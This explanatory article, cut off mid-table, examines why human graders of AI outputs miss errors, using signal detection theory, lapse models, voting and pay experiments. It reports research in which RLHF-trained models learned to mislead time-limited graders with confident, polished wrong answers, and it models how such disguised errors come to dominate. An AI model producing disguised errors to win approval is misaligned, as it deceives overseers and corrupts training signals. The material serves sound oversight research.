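# Why human graders miss errors in AI outputs: low effort and systematic bias

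## Who grades AI outputs and how their judgements go wrong

A grader is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct, good or safe, or which of two outputs is better. Developers rely on these judgements to train models, compare them and find dangerous failures. Graders often pass outputs that are wrong. Some of these errors come from low effort, such as haste or inattention. Others come from systematic bias, a tendency to err in a particular direction even when trying hard. Graders also make errors when they don't know enough to tell whether an output is right.

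*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such error. A grader had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a science-fiction story: were the story's rulers, the Belphins, robots or an alien race? Texts in this test average about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. The model chose the alien race and argued fluently that the Belphins came from another solar system, that they ran Earth, and that the text made clear they were not robots. It supported this with quotations from the story, though none of them settled the question. The right answer was robots, but the grader sided with the model, writing that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

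Laziness seems an unlikely explanation, because Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. During training they had dismissed applicants who agreed blindly with the model, and those who stayed used their full three minutes on average. The task didn't require special knowledge either, since the answer key was set by ordinary readers without a time limit, although they were answering the question rather than checking someone else's argument. One record isn't enough to tell whether more time would have helped. With another ten minutes, the grader might have read on and found the robots, or the quotations might already have convinced the grader, who would then have read the rest of the story as confirmation.

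Accepting a wrong output, as this grader did, is a miss, which Wen and colleagues call by its statistical name, a false positive. Rejecting a correct output is a false flag.

### The jobs graders do

Many graders only decide whether an output is correct. Developers use these verdicts to measure how well a model does a task, and sometimes to train it. Wen and colleagues also asked students with Python experience to judge programs, giving them ten minutes each and a window in which to write test cases and run the code.

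Much training data comes instead from choices between two outputs. On ChatbotArena, a public website, users type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Companies use these votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, but Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are often untrained and anonymous and may spend about a minute on the task. Paid graders work under more supervision, but not always for much longer. Crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a paper on biases in models that predict human preferences, were told that the whole job would take three to four minutes. The researchers also required close attention and a detailed written justification, and warned that they could not accept careless submissions.

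Developers use these judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Because asking people about every output would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The resulting model produces what the reward model predicts people will rate highly.

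Wen and colleagues write this chain as three quantities. $R^*$ is whether the output is really correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is whether a grader with limited time accepts it, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic stand-in for the grader, usually the reward model's score. RLHF optimizes only $R^{\text{train}}$. If graders tend to approve confident wrong answers, $R^{\text{human}}$ diverges from $R^*$, the reward model learns the same error, and training then rewards the model being trained for widening the gap.

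Graders who rate safety may have to decide whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model has lied. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", and their results suggest that this judgement can be unreliable. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which covered factual questions, reasoning, deception and unsafe actions. The most common answer among three people working without AI help was right 62.5% of the time. The items were hard, because Shi and colleagues kept only sets of questions on which the AI model they used for screening scored below 70%.

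Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail so that developers can record the failure and fix it. Unlike graders who judge the outputs they are given, red-teamers have to search for bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, assigns red teams to test whether safeguards against misuse hold. Red-teamers go wrong by failing to find a bad output, rather than by approving one they have seen, and finding nothing then counts as evidence that the system is safe.

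### Low effort, systematic bias and lack of knowledge

Low effort means that a grader gives a judgement less attention, time or checking than they could. Sometimes the grader is unwilling to do more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment, people who corrected machine-proposed labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. At the extreme, graders click without looking at the item. The lapse rate is the share of judgements that graders make this way.

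Other graders are willing to check carefully but don't have time. The grader with the Belphin story may have worked as hard as possible for three minutes. In that case, "low effort" describes how much checking the answer received, and any blame lies with whoever set the time limit.

Fatigue is a separate reason graders miss errors. In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an auditor who watches a stream of AI activity that is nearly all fine. It is hard to stay attentive under those conditions, and the auditor may have stopped looking closely by the time a rare failure appears. A generous time limit does not help much if the auditor is too tired to use it.

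Systematic bias is a tendency to err in a predictable direction, and neither trying harder nor averaging many judgements removes it. Suppose a grader compares a confident, wrong medical answer with a hesitant, correct one. She prefers the confident answer, and still prefers it after rereading both. Her colleagues agree because they respond to tone in the same way. Two biases matter especially for AI outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour and recall information that fits what one already believes, so a grader who has begun to think an answer is right looks for sentences that support it.

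Graders lack knowledge when they cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even with full attention and no bias. In AISI's example, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading it whether or how it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Lack of knowledge is easy to mistake for laziness or bias, because a grader who cannot follow a proof may skim and approve it, or may rely on how authoritative it sounds.

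Careful graders can disagree without either making an error. When a user asks for comments on a poem, one may prefer a blunt reply and another a kind one because they want different things from a critic. Irving and Askell expect disagreements about good and bad actions to persist across individuals and cultures even after people have overcome every bias and gap in their knowledge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise list "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgement, limited attention and checks that require expertise the grader lacks. Counting the minority view as carelessness would make graders look worse than they are and train the minority's preferences out of the model.

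The answer key can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues required the labels in their question sets to be at least 90% accurate. That is a reasonable standard, but if one label in ten were wrong, a flawless grader would appear to misjudge one item in ten. The problem may get worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) expect that researchers will find it harder to collect reliable reference answers from experts. One way around the problem is to plant known errors, called seeded errors, among the items and count how many the graders catch.

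### Why the cause matters

Paying graders more, giving them more time or hiring more of them can reduce the number of errors they miss, but each addresses only some of the causes.

Better pay can help when graders are able to check outputs but don't bother, though it won't give them skills they lack, such as reading code. It can also change verdicts without improving judgement, for instance if graders earn a bonus for every error they report. Graders may then lower their response criterion, which is how much evidence of error they need before objecting, so that they miss fewer errors but wrongly flag more correct outputs. Their sensitivity, which is how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones regardless of how readily they object, may not change.

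Extra time helps if graders were missing errors because they were rushed. Shi and colleagues report that accuracy did not consistently rise even when people took much longer. This finding justifies only caution, because some of the raters also had AI assistance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

Hiring more graders can make the verdict worse. Suppose three people judge the same wrong answer independently, and each has a 40% chance of accepting it. A majority accepts it about 35% of the time, which is slightly better than one grader alone. Now suppose the answer is polished in a way most people trust, so each grader has a 60% chance of accepting it. The majority then accepts it about 65% of the time, which is worse than one grader alone. Irving and Askell make this point with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, which shows that adding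 independent voters makes the majority more accurate if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong.

The difference between low effort and systematic bias matters even more in RLHF. If careless ratings are random, they add noise, and a developer can average much of it out by collecting more data. But a reward model learns a bias that most graders share, and more data of the same kind reinforces it. Errors that all go in one direction don't prove bias, however, because a lazy grader who accepts everything by default also produces them.

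Shah and colleagues' advice on red-teaming addresses low effort and shared blind spots separately. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team does, they suggest giving the team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also suggest keeping the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. If the builders attacked the safeguards themselves, spending more hours on it would do little to expose a weakness that none of them can imagine.

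### When a bias is a way of saving effort

Many biases may themselves be shortcuts, which makes low effort and systematic bias harder to separate in practice than the distinction above suggests. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate judgement, and Irving and Askell expect people's direct answers to reflect mostly the fast kind. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions "satisficing", in which people stop searching once they have found something that seems good enough. A grader who stops at the first plausible quotation saves effort, but she also errs predictably in favour of any output that puts a plausible quotation near the top.

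Automation bias can lead graders to miss errors, but it can also be a reasonable way to save effort. If a model has been right on 95 of the last 100 items, a grader who trusts it on the next one saves much work and will usually be right. Quick judgements are not reliable evidence of carelessness. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones, presumably because more thought would not help with the very hard ones.

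Low effort and systematic bias can be told apart by whether the errors persist when graders try harder. If graders stop favouring confident answers once they have the time and a reason to check, the cause was low effort, even if the errors looked like bias. If they still favour them, judging by confidence has become a habit, or they lack the knowledge to judge another way. Often the preference will probably shrink without disappearing, in which case both causes contribute to the same verdict.

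It can be hard to tell whether a biased judgement comes from low effort, and hiring is a familiar example. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers, varied whether the names sounded White or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. The experiment leaves little doubt that the employers were biased, but it does not show whether they used the name as a shortcut while skimming or would have made the same decisions after an hour with each résumé.

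### How the question entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 paper because one promising approach was to ask people many questions about what they want and train AI on the answers, but hardly anyone was studying whether those answers were any good. They expected people to answer wrongly for four reasons: biases, missing knowledge, limited capacity to think a problem through (especially in a short time), and questions whose right answer depends on the community. They did not include unwillingness to try among these reasons.

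Given these limits, Irving and Askell suggested that the right answer might be the one a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. No grader will ever be in that position, so they looked at methods that might bring graders closer to it, above all debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Strong judges could use the arguments to catch errors they would never have found alone, but judges with a strong confirmation bias might simply reward whichever side supported what they already believed.

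Irving and Askell proposed debate experiments with people in every role, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. They had already tried a few informally. In one, experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the judge, a layperson who was present throughout, wrongly sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate. In OpenAI's announcement of their paper, they wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

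AISI took up the programme and credits their paper as its inspiration. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, industry and philanthropists, offers money for the work. Under the heading "Systematic human error", AISI lists limited attention beside cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. Inattention that regularly lets the same sort of output through will skew a training signal just as a prejudice would. AISI assumes that a true answer exists and that the model knows more about the task than its human raters do. It then asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters should discuss their verdicts first, and whether more time to reflect would help or hurt. More time could hurt because a rater who takes twice as long over each item judges half as many, so the gain in accuracy has to outweigh the loss of data.

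## What models of judgement predict for careless and for biased graders

Two graders can miss the same share of wrong outputs, one because she skips some items and the other because she reads them all but believes them too easily. Counting the correct outputs they flag as wrong, as well as their misses, helps tell them apart. Signal detection theory combines the two counts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

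### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory starts from the fact that perception is noisy. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of holding a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. The 20-gram weight usually feels heavier, but sometimes the lighter one does, because the nervous system adds random error to each sensation. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that such sensations vary the way physical measurements do. Mistakes can then be used to measure how close two sensations are, because people confuse the weights more often when the sensations are closer together.

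Grading fits the same scheme if each output looks more or less suspicious to the grader. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The grader flags an output when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her response criterion. Two percentages describe her grading: $H$, the share of wrong outputs she flags, and $F$, the share of right outputs she flags. Both are needed because a grader who flags everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only wrong outputs.

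In its simplest form, the theory assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), and the criterion, written $c$, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

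$d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When $d'$ is zero, the grader cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. $c$ is the distance between her criterion and the midpoint of the curves. A positive $c$ means she needs a lot of evidence before she objects, and a negative $c$ means she objects readily. Some sources, such as OECS, leave out the minus sign in the formula for $c$, which swaps the meaning of positive and negative.

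An attentive grader might flag 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Since $z(80\%)$ is 0.84 and $z(10\%)$ is −1.28, her $d'$ is about 2.12 and her $c$ about 0.22. She tells right outputs from wrong ones fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting.

Plain accuracy mixes these two quantities. OECS compares two people in a memory test who say whether each face they see appeared on an earlier list. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces old, but also calls 16% of the new ones old. The other does so for 98% of the old faces and half of the new ones. Both have a $d'$ of about 2 and differ only in how readily they answer "old", but their average accuracy is 84% and 74%, which makes the first person's memory look better.

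Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if sensitivity were declining instead. The paper also reports that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because their criteria differed. After this was discovered, radiologists were instructed to check every image with a low threshold for suspicion, then recheck the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

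Instructions alone can shift a criterion substantially. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports a target-detection experiment in which the average $c$ was −0.13 when the task emphasized finding targets and 0.73 when it emphasized avoiding false alarms. Participants' sensitivity stayed about the same.

These measures separate a grader's ability from their criterion only if the bell-curve assumptions hold. If the two curves differ in width, $d'$ changes with the criterion even when the grader's ability does not. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal widths especially doubtful. Testing it requires ratings on a scale, such as from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong", rather than accept-or-reject verdicts.

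### Adding inattention to the model

Signal detection theory assumes that the grader looks at every item, but careless graders do not. Researchers therefore often add a lapse rate. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* treats each choice as coming from one of two sources: a judgement that depends on the item, or a fixed habit of answering that does not. For graders this gives

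$$H = (1-\lambda)h + \lambda g, \qquad F = (1-\lambda)f + \lambda g.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lapse rate, $h$ and $f$ are the shares of wrong and right outputs that the grader flags when she pays attention, and $g$ is the share she flags when she does not.

Suppose the attentive grader becomes careless and accepts 40% of outputs unread. She never flags an output she hasn't read, so $g$ is zero. Both her rates fall to 60% of their previous values, from 80% to 48% for catches and from 10% to 6% for false flags. The formulas give a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about 0.8. These values suggest that she has become less sensitive and much more reluctant to object, but her judgement of the outputs she reads has not changed.

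The result depends on how she grades the outputs she doesn't read. If she flipped a coin for the unread 40%, she would flag 68% of wrong outputs and 26% of right ones. Her $d'$ would drop to 1.1, but her $c$ would be 0.09, so she would seem almost unbiased. The shift in the criterion therefore comes from her default answer. Most grading jobs make it easier to accept an output than to reject it and explain why, so carelessness will often look like a bias towards accepting.

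### Three graders who catch 48% of errors

Two other graders catch the same 48% without skipping anything. The trusting grader is as sensitive as the attentive one but needs more evidence before she objects. With a $d'$ of 2.12, she catches 48% of errors and flags about 1.5% of correct outputs. The misled grader catches 90% of plain errors but only 6% of errors that something makes convincing, such as a confident tone or an impressive list of references. If half the errors are of each kind, she catches 48% overall. She still flags 10% of correct outputs.

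| Grader | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Careless | 48% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Trusting | 48% | 1.5% | 2.12 | 1.1 |
| Misled | 48% | 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The careless and trusting graders both miss more errors and raise fewer false flags than the attentive one, but they differ in how much their false flags fall. Skipping items removes good and bad objections in equal proportion, so the careless grader's objections are as reliable as the attentive grader's, and both graders flag wrong outputs at eight times the rate of right ones. The trusting grader applies a stricter criterion, which removes mostly bad objections, and so flags wrong outputs at about 32 times the rate of right ones.

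To distinguish the careless grader's 6% rate of false flags from the trusting grader's 1.5%, a developer would need about 275 right outputs per grader at the usual standards (a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one). At ten minutes an output, that is about 46 hours of work for each grader. A test with only 25 right outputs is little use, because the trusting grader would raise no false flags about two times in three, and the careless grader would raise none about one time in five. When a grader raises no false flags, $d'$ can't be calculated, because $z(0\%)$ is infinite. OECS recommends entering half a false flag in such cases, which makes $d'$ calculable but adds no information about the grader.

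The answer key also has to be very accurate. If one in ten of the outputs it marks as right is actually wrong, the graders will appear to raise false flags on about 10% and 6% of them, and the developer will need about 700 outputs for each grader.

Very obvious errors make it easier to tell the two graders apart. Suppose a blatant error looks five standard deviations more suspicious than a typical correct output. The trusting grader will flag nearly all such errors, because they pass even her strict criterion. The careless grader will flag only 60%, because she never looks at the rest. If the items include ten blatant errors, the careless grader will miss two or more about 95% of the time, and the trusting grader almost never will. *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that researchers can't tell from experimental data alone which wrong answers came from inattention, but they can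 estimate the lapse rate with easy "catch trials". The test works only if graders can't recognise the planted errors without reading them.

Confidence ratings can help too. If graders rate how suspicious each output looks, the developer can count mild doubts as objections. This would raise the trusting grader's catch rate back to 80%, but with 10% false flags. If the careless grader gives the lowest suspicion rating to everything she hasn't read, her catch rate can't exceed 60% unless the developer counts that rating as an objection too.

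The misled grader catches plain errors, so her problem appears only when someone sorts the errors by type. Her $d'$ is about 2.6 on plain errors and about −0.3 on disguised ones. The negative value means that disguised errors look slightly less suspicious to her than right outputs do. A grader who simply lacked the knowledge to spot them would flag them as often as right outputs, and her $d'$ would be zero. The misled grader flags 6% of disguised errors where the ignorant one would flag 10%, and it would take about 700 disguised errors and 700 right outputs to establish that difference. Bias and ignorance can therefore be very hard to tell apart from verdicts alone, even when the developer knows which errors to look at.

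### What happens when several graders judge the same output

Developers often have several people grade each output. They may reject it if anyone objects, or take a majority vote. Suppose five graders of the same type judge each output, and their judgements are independent given the type of output.

| Five graders | Errors caught if any may flag | False flags if any may flag | Errors caught by majority | False flags by majority |
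|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | over 99% | 41% | 94% | 0.9% |
| Careless | 96% | 27% | 46% | 0.2% |
| Trusting | 96% | 7% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| Misled | 63% | 41% | 50% | 0.9% |

Adding graders helps far more when they are careless than when they are misled. If one objection is enough to flag an output, five careless graders catch 96% of errors, because all five are unlikely to miss the same one. They also wrongly flag 27% of right outputs, up from 6% for a single grader. Five misled graders catch nearly every plain error but only about 27% of the disguised ones, or 63% of errors overall, and they wrongly flag 41% of right outputs.

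Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority vote does not help the careless graders, who each miss slightly more than half of the errors. With five graders, voting raises an individual accuracy of 70% to 84% but lowers one of 30% to 16%. For the misled graders, voting raises the catch rate on plain errors from 90% to 99% and lowers it on disguised errors from 6% to 0.2%. Their overall catch rate barely changes, which hides that they now miss almost every disguised error.

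The figure of 96% for careless graders is optimistic because it assumes that graders who read a wrong output miss the error independently of one another. Some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose that everyone who reads the outputs misses the same fifth of the errors and catches the rest. Five careless graders would then catch about 79% of the errors between them, roughly what one attentive grader catches alone. Adding graders can make up for unread outputs, but not for errors that every grader would miss on reading.

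### Correcting graders whose habits are known

A developer who knows how a grader errs can sometimes correct for the errors. A confusion matrix shows, for each true category, how often the grader assigns each label. For accept-or-reject grading, its entries are $H$, $F$, $1-H$ and $1-F$.

A grader with low accuracy can be more useful to the developer than one with high accuracy. If a grader misreads the instructions and reverses every label, her accuracy is zero, but the developer can recover every correct label by reversing her verdicts. A grader who accepts every output has an accuracy of 90% if 90% of outputs are right, but her verdicts give the developer no information about which ones are right, because she would have accepted them either way.

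In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) turned this idea into a quality score for crowd workers. They replace each label with the probabilities of the true categories, given the worker's confusion matrix. Slides by Ipeirotis (2011) show the calculation for a task with four labels (G, P, R and X). When a good worker answers G, the item has a 99% chance of being G and a 1% chance of being P. When a spammer who labels at random answers G, each category has a 25% chance. A label drawn at random from these probabilities would be wrong about 2% of the time for the good worker and 75% of the time for the spammer. In this example, the score is one minus the ratio of the worker's error rate to the spammer's, so the good worker gets about 97% and the spammer gets zero.

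Real workers can come very close to always giving the same answer. King's course slides, *quality assurance*, describe a worker who labelled 99.9% of G websites as G, which looks excellent, but also gave that label to 99.2% of X websites. The slides conclude that the worker seems to be a spammer. Signal detection theory suggests that the worker had some ability to tell the sites apart, because they labelled X sites as X at about 16 times the rate for G sites. That gives a $d'$ of about 0.9 with an extremely strict criterion. However, a few labels can determine the result at such extreme rates, and X labels this rare are of little use even if they are reliable.

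These corrections need a confusion matrix, and estimating one requires either the correct answers or a way to infer them. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for inferring them without an answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates every grader's confusion matrix from those answers. It then uses the matrices to weight the graders' labels and work out new answers, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

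The method can identify a careless grader among attentive ones, because she disagrees with them in a way that doesn't depend on the item. It fails if most graders are misled in the same way, because they agree that outputs with disguised errors are right. The method then counts those outputs as right and estimates that each grader catches about 90% of errors, when the true figure is 48%. If one grader notices the disguised errors, the method counts her correct objections as false flags and lowers its estimate of her accuracy.

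### Why a pattern does not reveal its cause

Even with unlimited data, $H$ and $F$ would describe what a grader does but not why. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show that we cannot infer a change in what she sees from a change in $d'$, or a decision to be lenient from a change in $c$.

One study simulated ten observers judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm) under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. The tails made each line look 13% longer or shorter, and the observers never changed the perceived length above which they answered "long". The illusion was therefore entirely in what the observers saw. It still changed $c$, the measure of response bias, and left $d'$, the measure of sensitivity, unchanged,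 because the tails shifted the perceived length of short and long lines in the same direction.

A polished style could have the same effect on a grader. The trusting grader needs an output to look about 0.9 standard deviations more suspicious than the attentive grader does before she flags it. If good formatting made every output, right or wrong, look that much less suspicious, an attentive grader with her usual criterion would produce the same figures as the trusting grader. The trusting grader has chosen to give outputs the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because her instructions warned against false flags, and clearer instructions might be enough to correct her. The grader influenced by formatting doesn't realize she is being lenient, and telling her to be stricter would also make her reject more correct outputs that lack polish.

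The same ambiguity arises when people judge arguments, which they tend to accept more readily if they already believe the conclusion. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* explains that the data may fit two accounts equally well. Believing the conclusion may make the argument seem stronger, or it may lower how strong an argument must seem before people accept it. An analysis that rules out one account in advance will attribute the effect to the other. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* similarly concludes that, in choices between two options, a single response curve can't separate a bias in perception from a bias in decision.

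Lapse rates have the same weakness, since the model counts any error that does not depend on the evidence as a lapse. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* explains that researchers who leave lapses out of their model attribute errors caused by inattention to the person's reasoning. Including lapses can make the reasoning look better than it was, because some errors caused by flawed reasoning may be counted as lapses.

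A lapse rate can be a misleading measure of inattention. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether clicks, flashes or both came at a high or low rate. The lapse rate was 21% for clicks, 17% for flashes and 6% for both together. To test whether two signals simply held the rats' attention better, the researchers kept both signals but made the flashes uninformative by setting their rate very close to the boundary between high and low. The rats could notice this only if they were attending, so if inattention caused the lapses, the lapse rate should have stayed the same. Instead it went up. The results fitted better with exploration, in which an uncertain animal sometimes tries the option that seems worse in case it brings a reward.

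Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, found another source of errors that look like inattention. They analysed 152 rats that had to choose the side with more clicks. After a reward on the right, for example, a typical rat started the next trial leaning to the right, and a strong enough leaning could outweigh clear evidence. Some of these errors looked like random lapses when the researchers pooled all trials. On average, 17% of lapses varied with the previous trials, though the figure differed widely between rats.

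Both studies show that a lapse rate does not directly measure inattention. A grader who passes an obvious error may not have read it, or she may have seen ten good answers in a row and expected the next to be good too. But the studies tested rats working for water, and neither shows that people checking essays or code explore or carry over expectations from one item to the next.

### Why saving effort can produce a bias

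Two theories explain how low effort can itself lead to errors in a predictable direction. One is satisficing, which survey researchers use to explain careless answers. A respondent who wants to finish may choose the first acceptable option or agree with whatever statement she sees. The theory predicts more satisficing when the question is hard and when the respondent is less able or less motivated. All three conditions can occur in grading.

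In resource-rational analysis, such shortcuts are a sensible use of limited time and attention. People check something when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort. Suppose that reading an output carefully takes $1 worth of a grader's time and gives her an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one, and that she earns $10 for each error she catches. Reading is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 12.5%. If, in her experience, 25% of clumsy outputs and 5% of polished ones have been wrong, she can expect to earn $2 from reading a clumsy output and 40 cents from reading a polished one. So she reads the clumsy ones and accepts the polished ones.

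This grader can have the same record as the misled grader without being misled. If she catches 90% of the errors she reads, but reads every clumsy output and only one polished output in 15, she will catch 90% of the errors in clumsy outputs and 6% of those in polished ones. Her lapse rate depends on how the output looks, so her low effort is also a systematic bias. Her policy may have been reasonable when she adopted it. If the model later learns to polish its mistakes and nobody tells her which verdicts were wrong, she has no reason to change it.

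Resource-rational analysis predicts that higher pay would change how a grader works if she skips polished outputs, but not if she reads them and believes their errors. If the reward for a caught error rose from $10 to $30, reading a polished output would be worth $1.20, and the grader who skips them would start reading them. The other grader already reads everything. Without a prediction like this, a theorist could make almost any error look sensible by deciding afterwards how much effort attention required.

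### What a reward model learns from each kind of error

A simple formula describes how careless choices affect a reward model's training data. Suppose that attentive graders prefer output A to output B with probability $p$, and that each recorded choice then has a chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping at random. A appears as the winner if graders preferred it and the choice did not flip, or if they preferred B and it did:

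$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon.$$

A grader who chooses at random on 40% of pairs has an $\varepsilon$ of 20%, because half of her random choices match what she would have chosen anyway. If 70% of attentive graders prefer A, then 62% of the choices recorded at this $\varepsilon$ will favour it. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, random flips weaken the preference but never change which of two outputs comes out ahead. In this example, the developer needs about three times as many comparisons to establish the preference with the same confidence. At exactly one half the choices contain no information, and above it the order reverses.

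This result holds only if the flips are unrelated to the outputs. A grader who always picks the answer on the left meets this condition if the software shuffles the positions, but not if one model's answers always appear on the left. With limited data, random errors also leave the reward model with some mistaken scores. Training can then push a model towards outputs that score well only because of those mistakes, though more data would reduce the problem.

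By contrast, a bias towards a feature of the outputs can make a wrong output score higher than a right one, however much data the developer collects. The misled grader accepts 94% of disguised errors, 90% of right outputs and 10% of plain errors, so a reward model that predicts her verdicts accurately will score disguised errors above right outputs. The careless grader also accepts far too many wrong outputs (52%), but she accepts 94% of right ones, so a reward model trained on her verdicts still scores right outputs higher.

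RLHF then changes the outputs that graders see. At the start of training, half of the errors are disguised and the misled grader catches 48% of all errors. The model earns more reward for disguised errors than for plain ones, so it produces more of them. Once nine in ten errors are disguised, she catches only about 14%, although she grades exactly as before. Her approval rate rises, and a developer with no other measure of quality would conclude that the model was improving. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF did make models better at misleading their graders.

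## Experiments that change pay, time or workload

Higher pay should make a grader who skips outputs read more of them, but it should not help a grader who already reads them and believes their errors. A researcher can therefore test for low effort by raising the reward for care, or making checking easier, for a randomly chosen half of the graders. If that half misses fewer errors than the other, low effort caused at least some of the misses.

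An experiment in which misses stay the same is harder to interpret. The reward may have been too small to make anyone work harder, in which case the experiment never tested effort. Or the graders may have worked harder but lacked the knowledge to find the errors. A null result counts against low effort as the explanation only if effort rose and the graders were capable of the task. Researchers usually measure effort by the time people take, which is crude because someone can stare at a page for five minutes without checking anything.

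### Paying a month's income for a right answer

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in reasoning, often in studies that used hypothetical questions or small payments. Some economists suspect that people would avoid these errors if enough money were at stake. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover bonuses larger than a month's income.

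Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The researchers picked one of the last two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. The median student's income was about $120 a month. The unpaid questions always came first, so only the comparison between $1.30 and $130 is randomized. The students seem to have taken the offer seriously, since about two-thirds later remembered the exact amount and the laboratory strictly forbids deceiving participants.

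The questions tested four well-known errors:

- **Intuitive answers.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
- **Base-rate neglect.** One woman in a hundred has breast cancer. A test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. Students saw one problem like this in percentages and another in numbers of people, with a diagram.
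- **Failure to look for counterexamples.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and someone claims that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Only the 8 and the brown card can disprove this, but people often turn over the green one. In a more familiar version, students enforced a minimum drinking age in a bar and had to pick out the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.
- **Anchoring.** Students generated an arbitrary number, close to either 20 or 80, from their phone number and year of birth. They said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, for example, and then estimated the time. The arbitrary number pulled their estimates towards it.

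Students who could earn $130 spent 39% longer on each question, or about 72 seconds more, than those who could earn $1.30. Students offered $1.30 were no slower than those offered no bonus. The table gives approximate results for the questions with right and wrong answers, based on Enke and colleagues' regressions. The last column is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, so a larger improvement is unlikely.

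| Question | Extra time at $130 | Right at $1.30 | Right at $130 | Largest plausible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answers | 35% | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, in numbers of people | 52% | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
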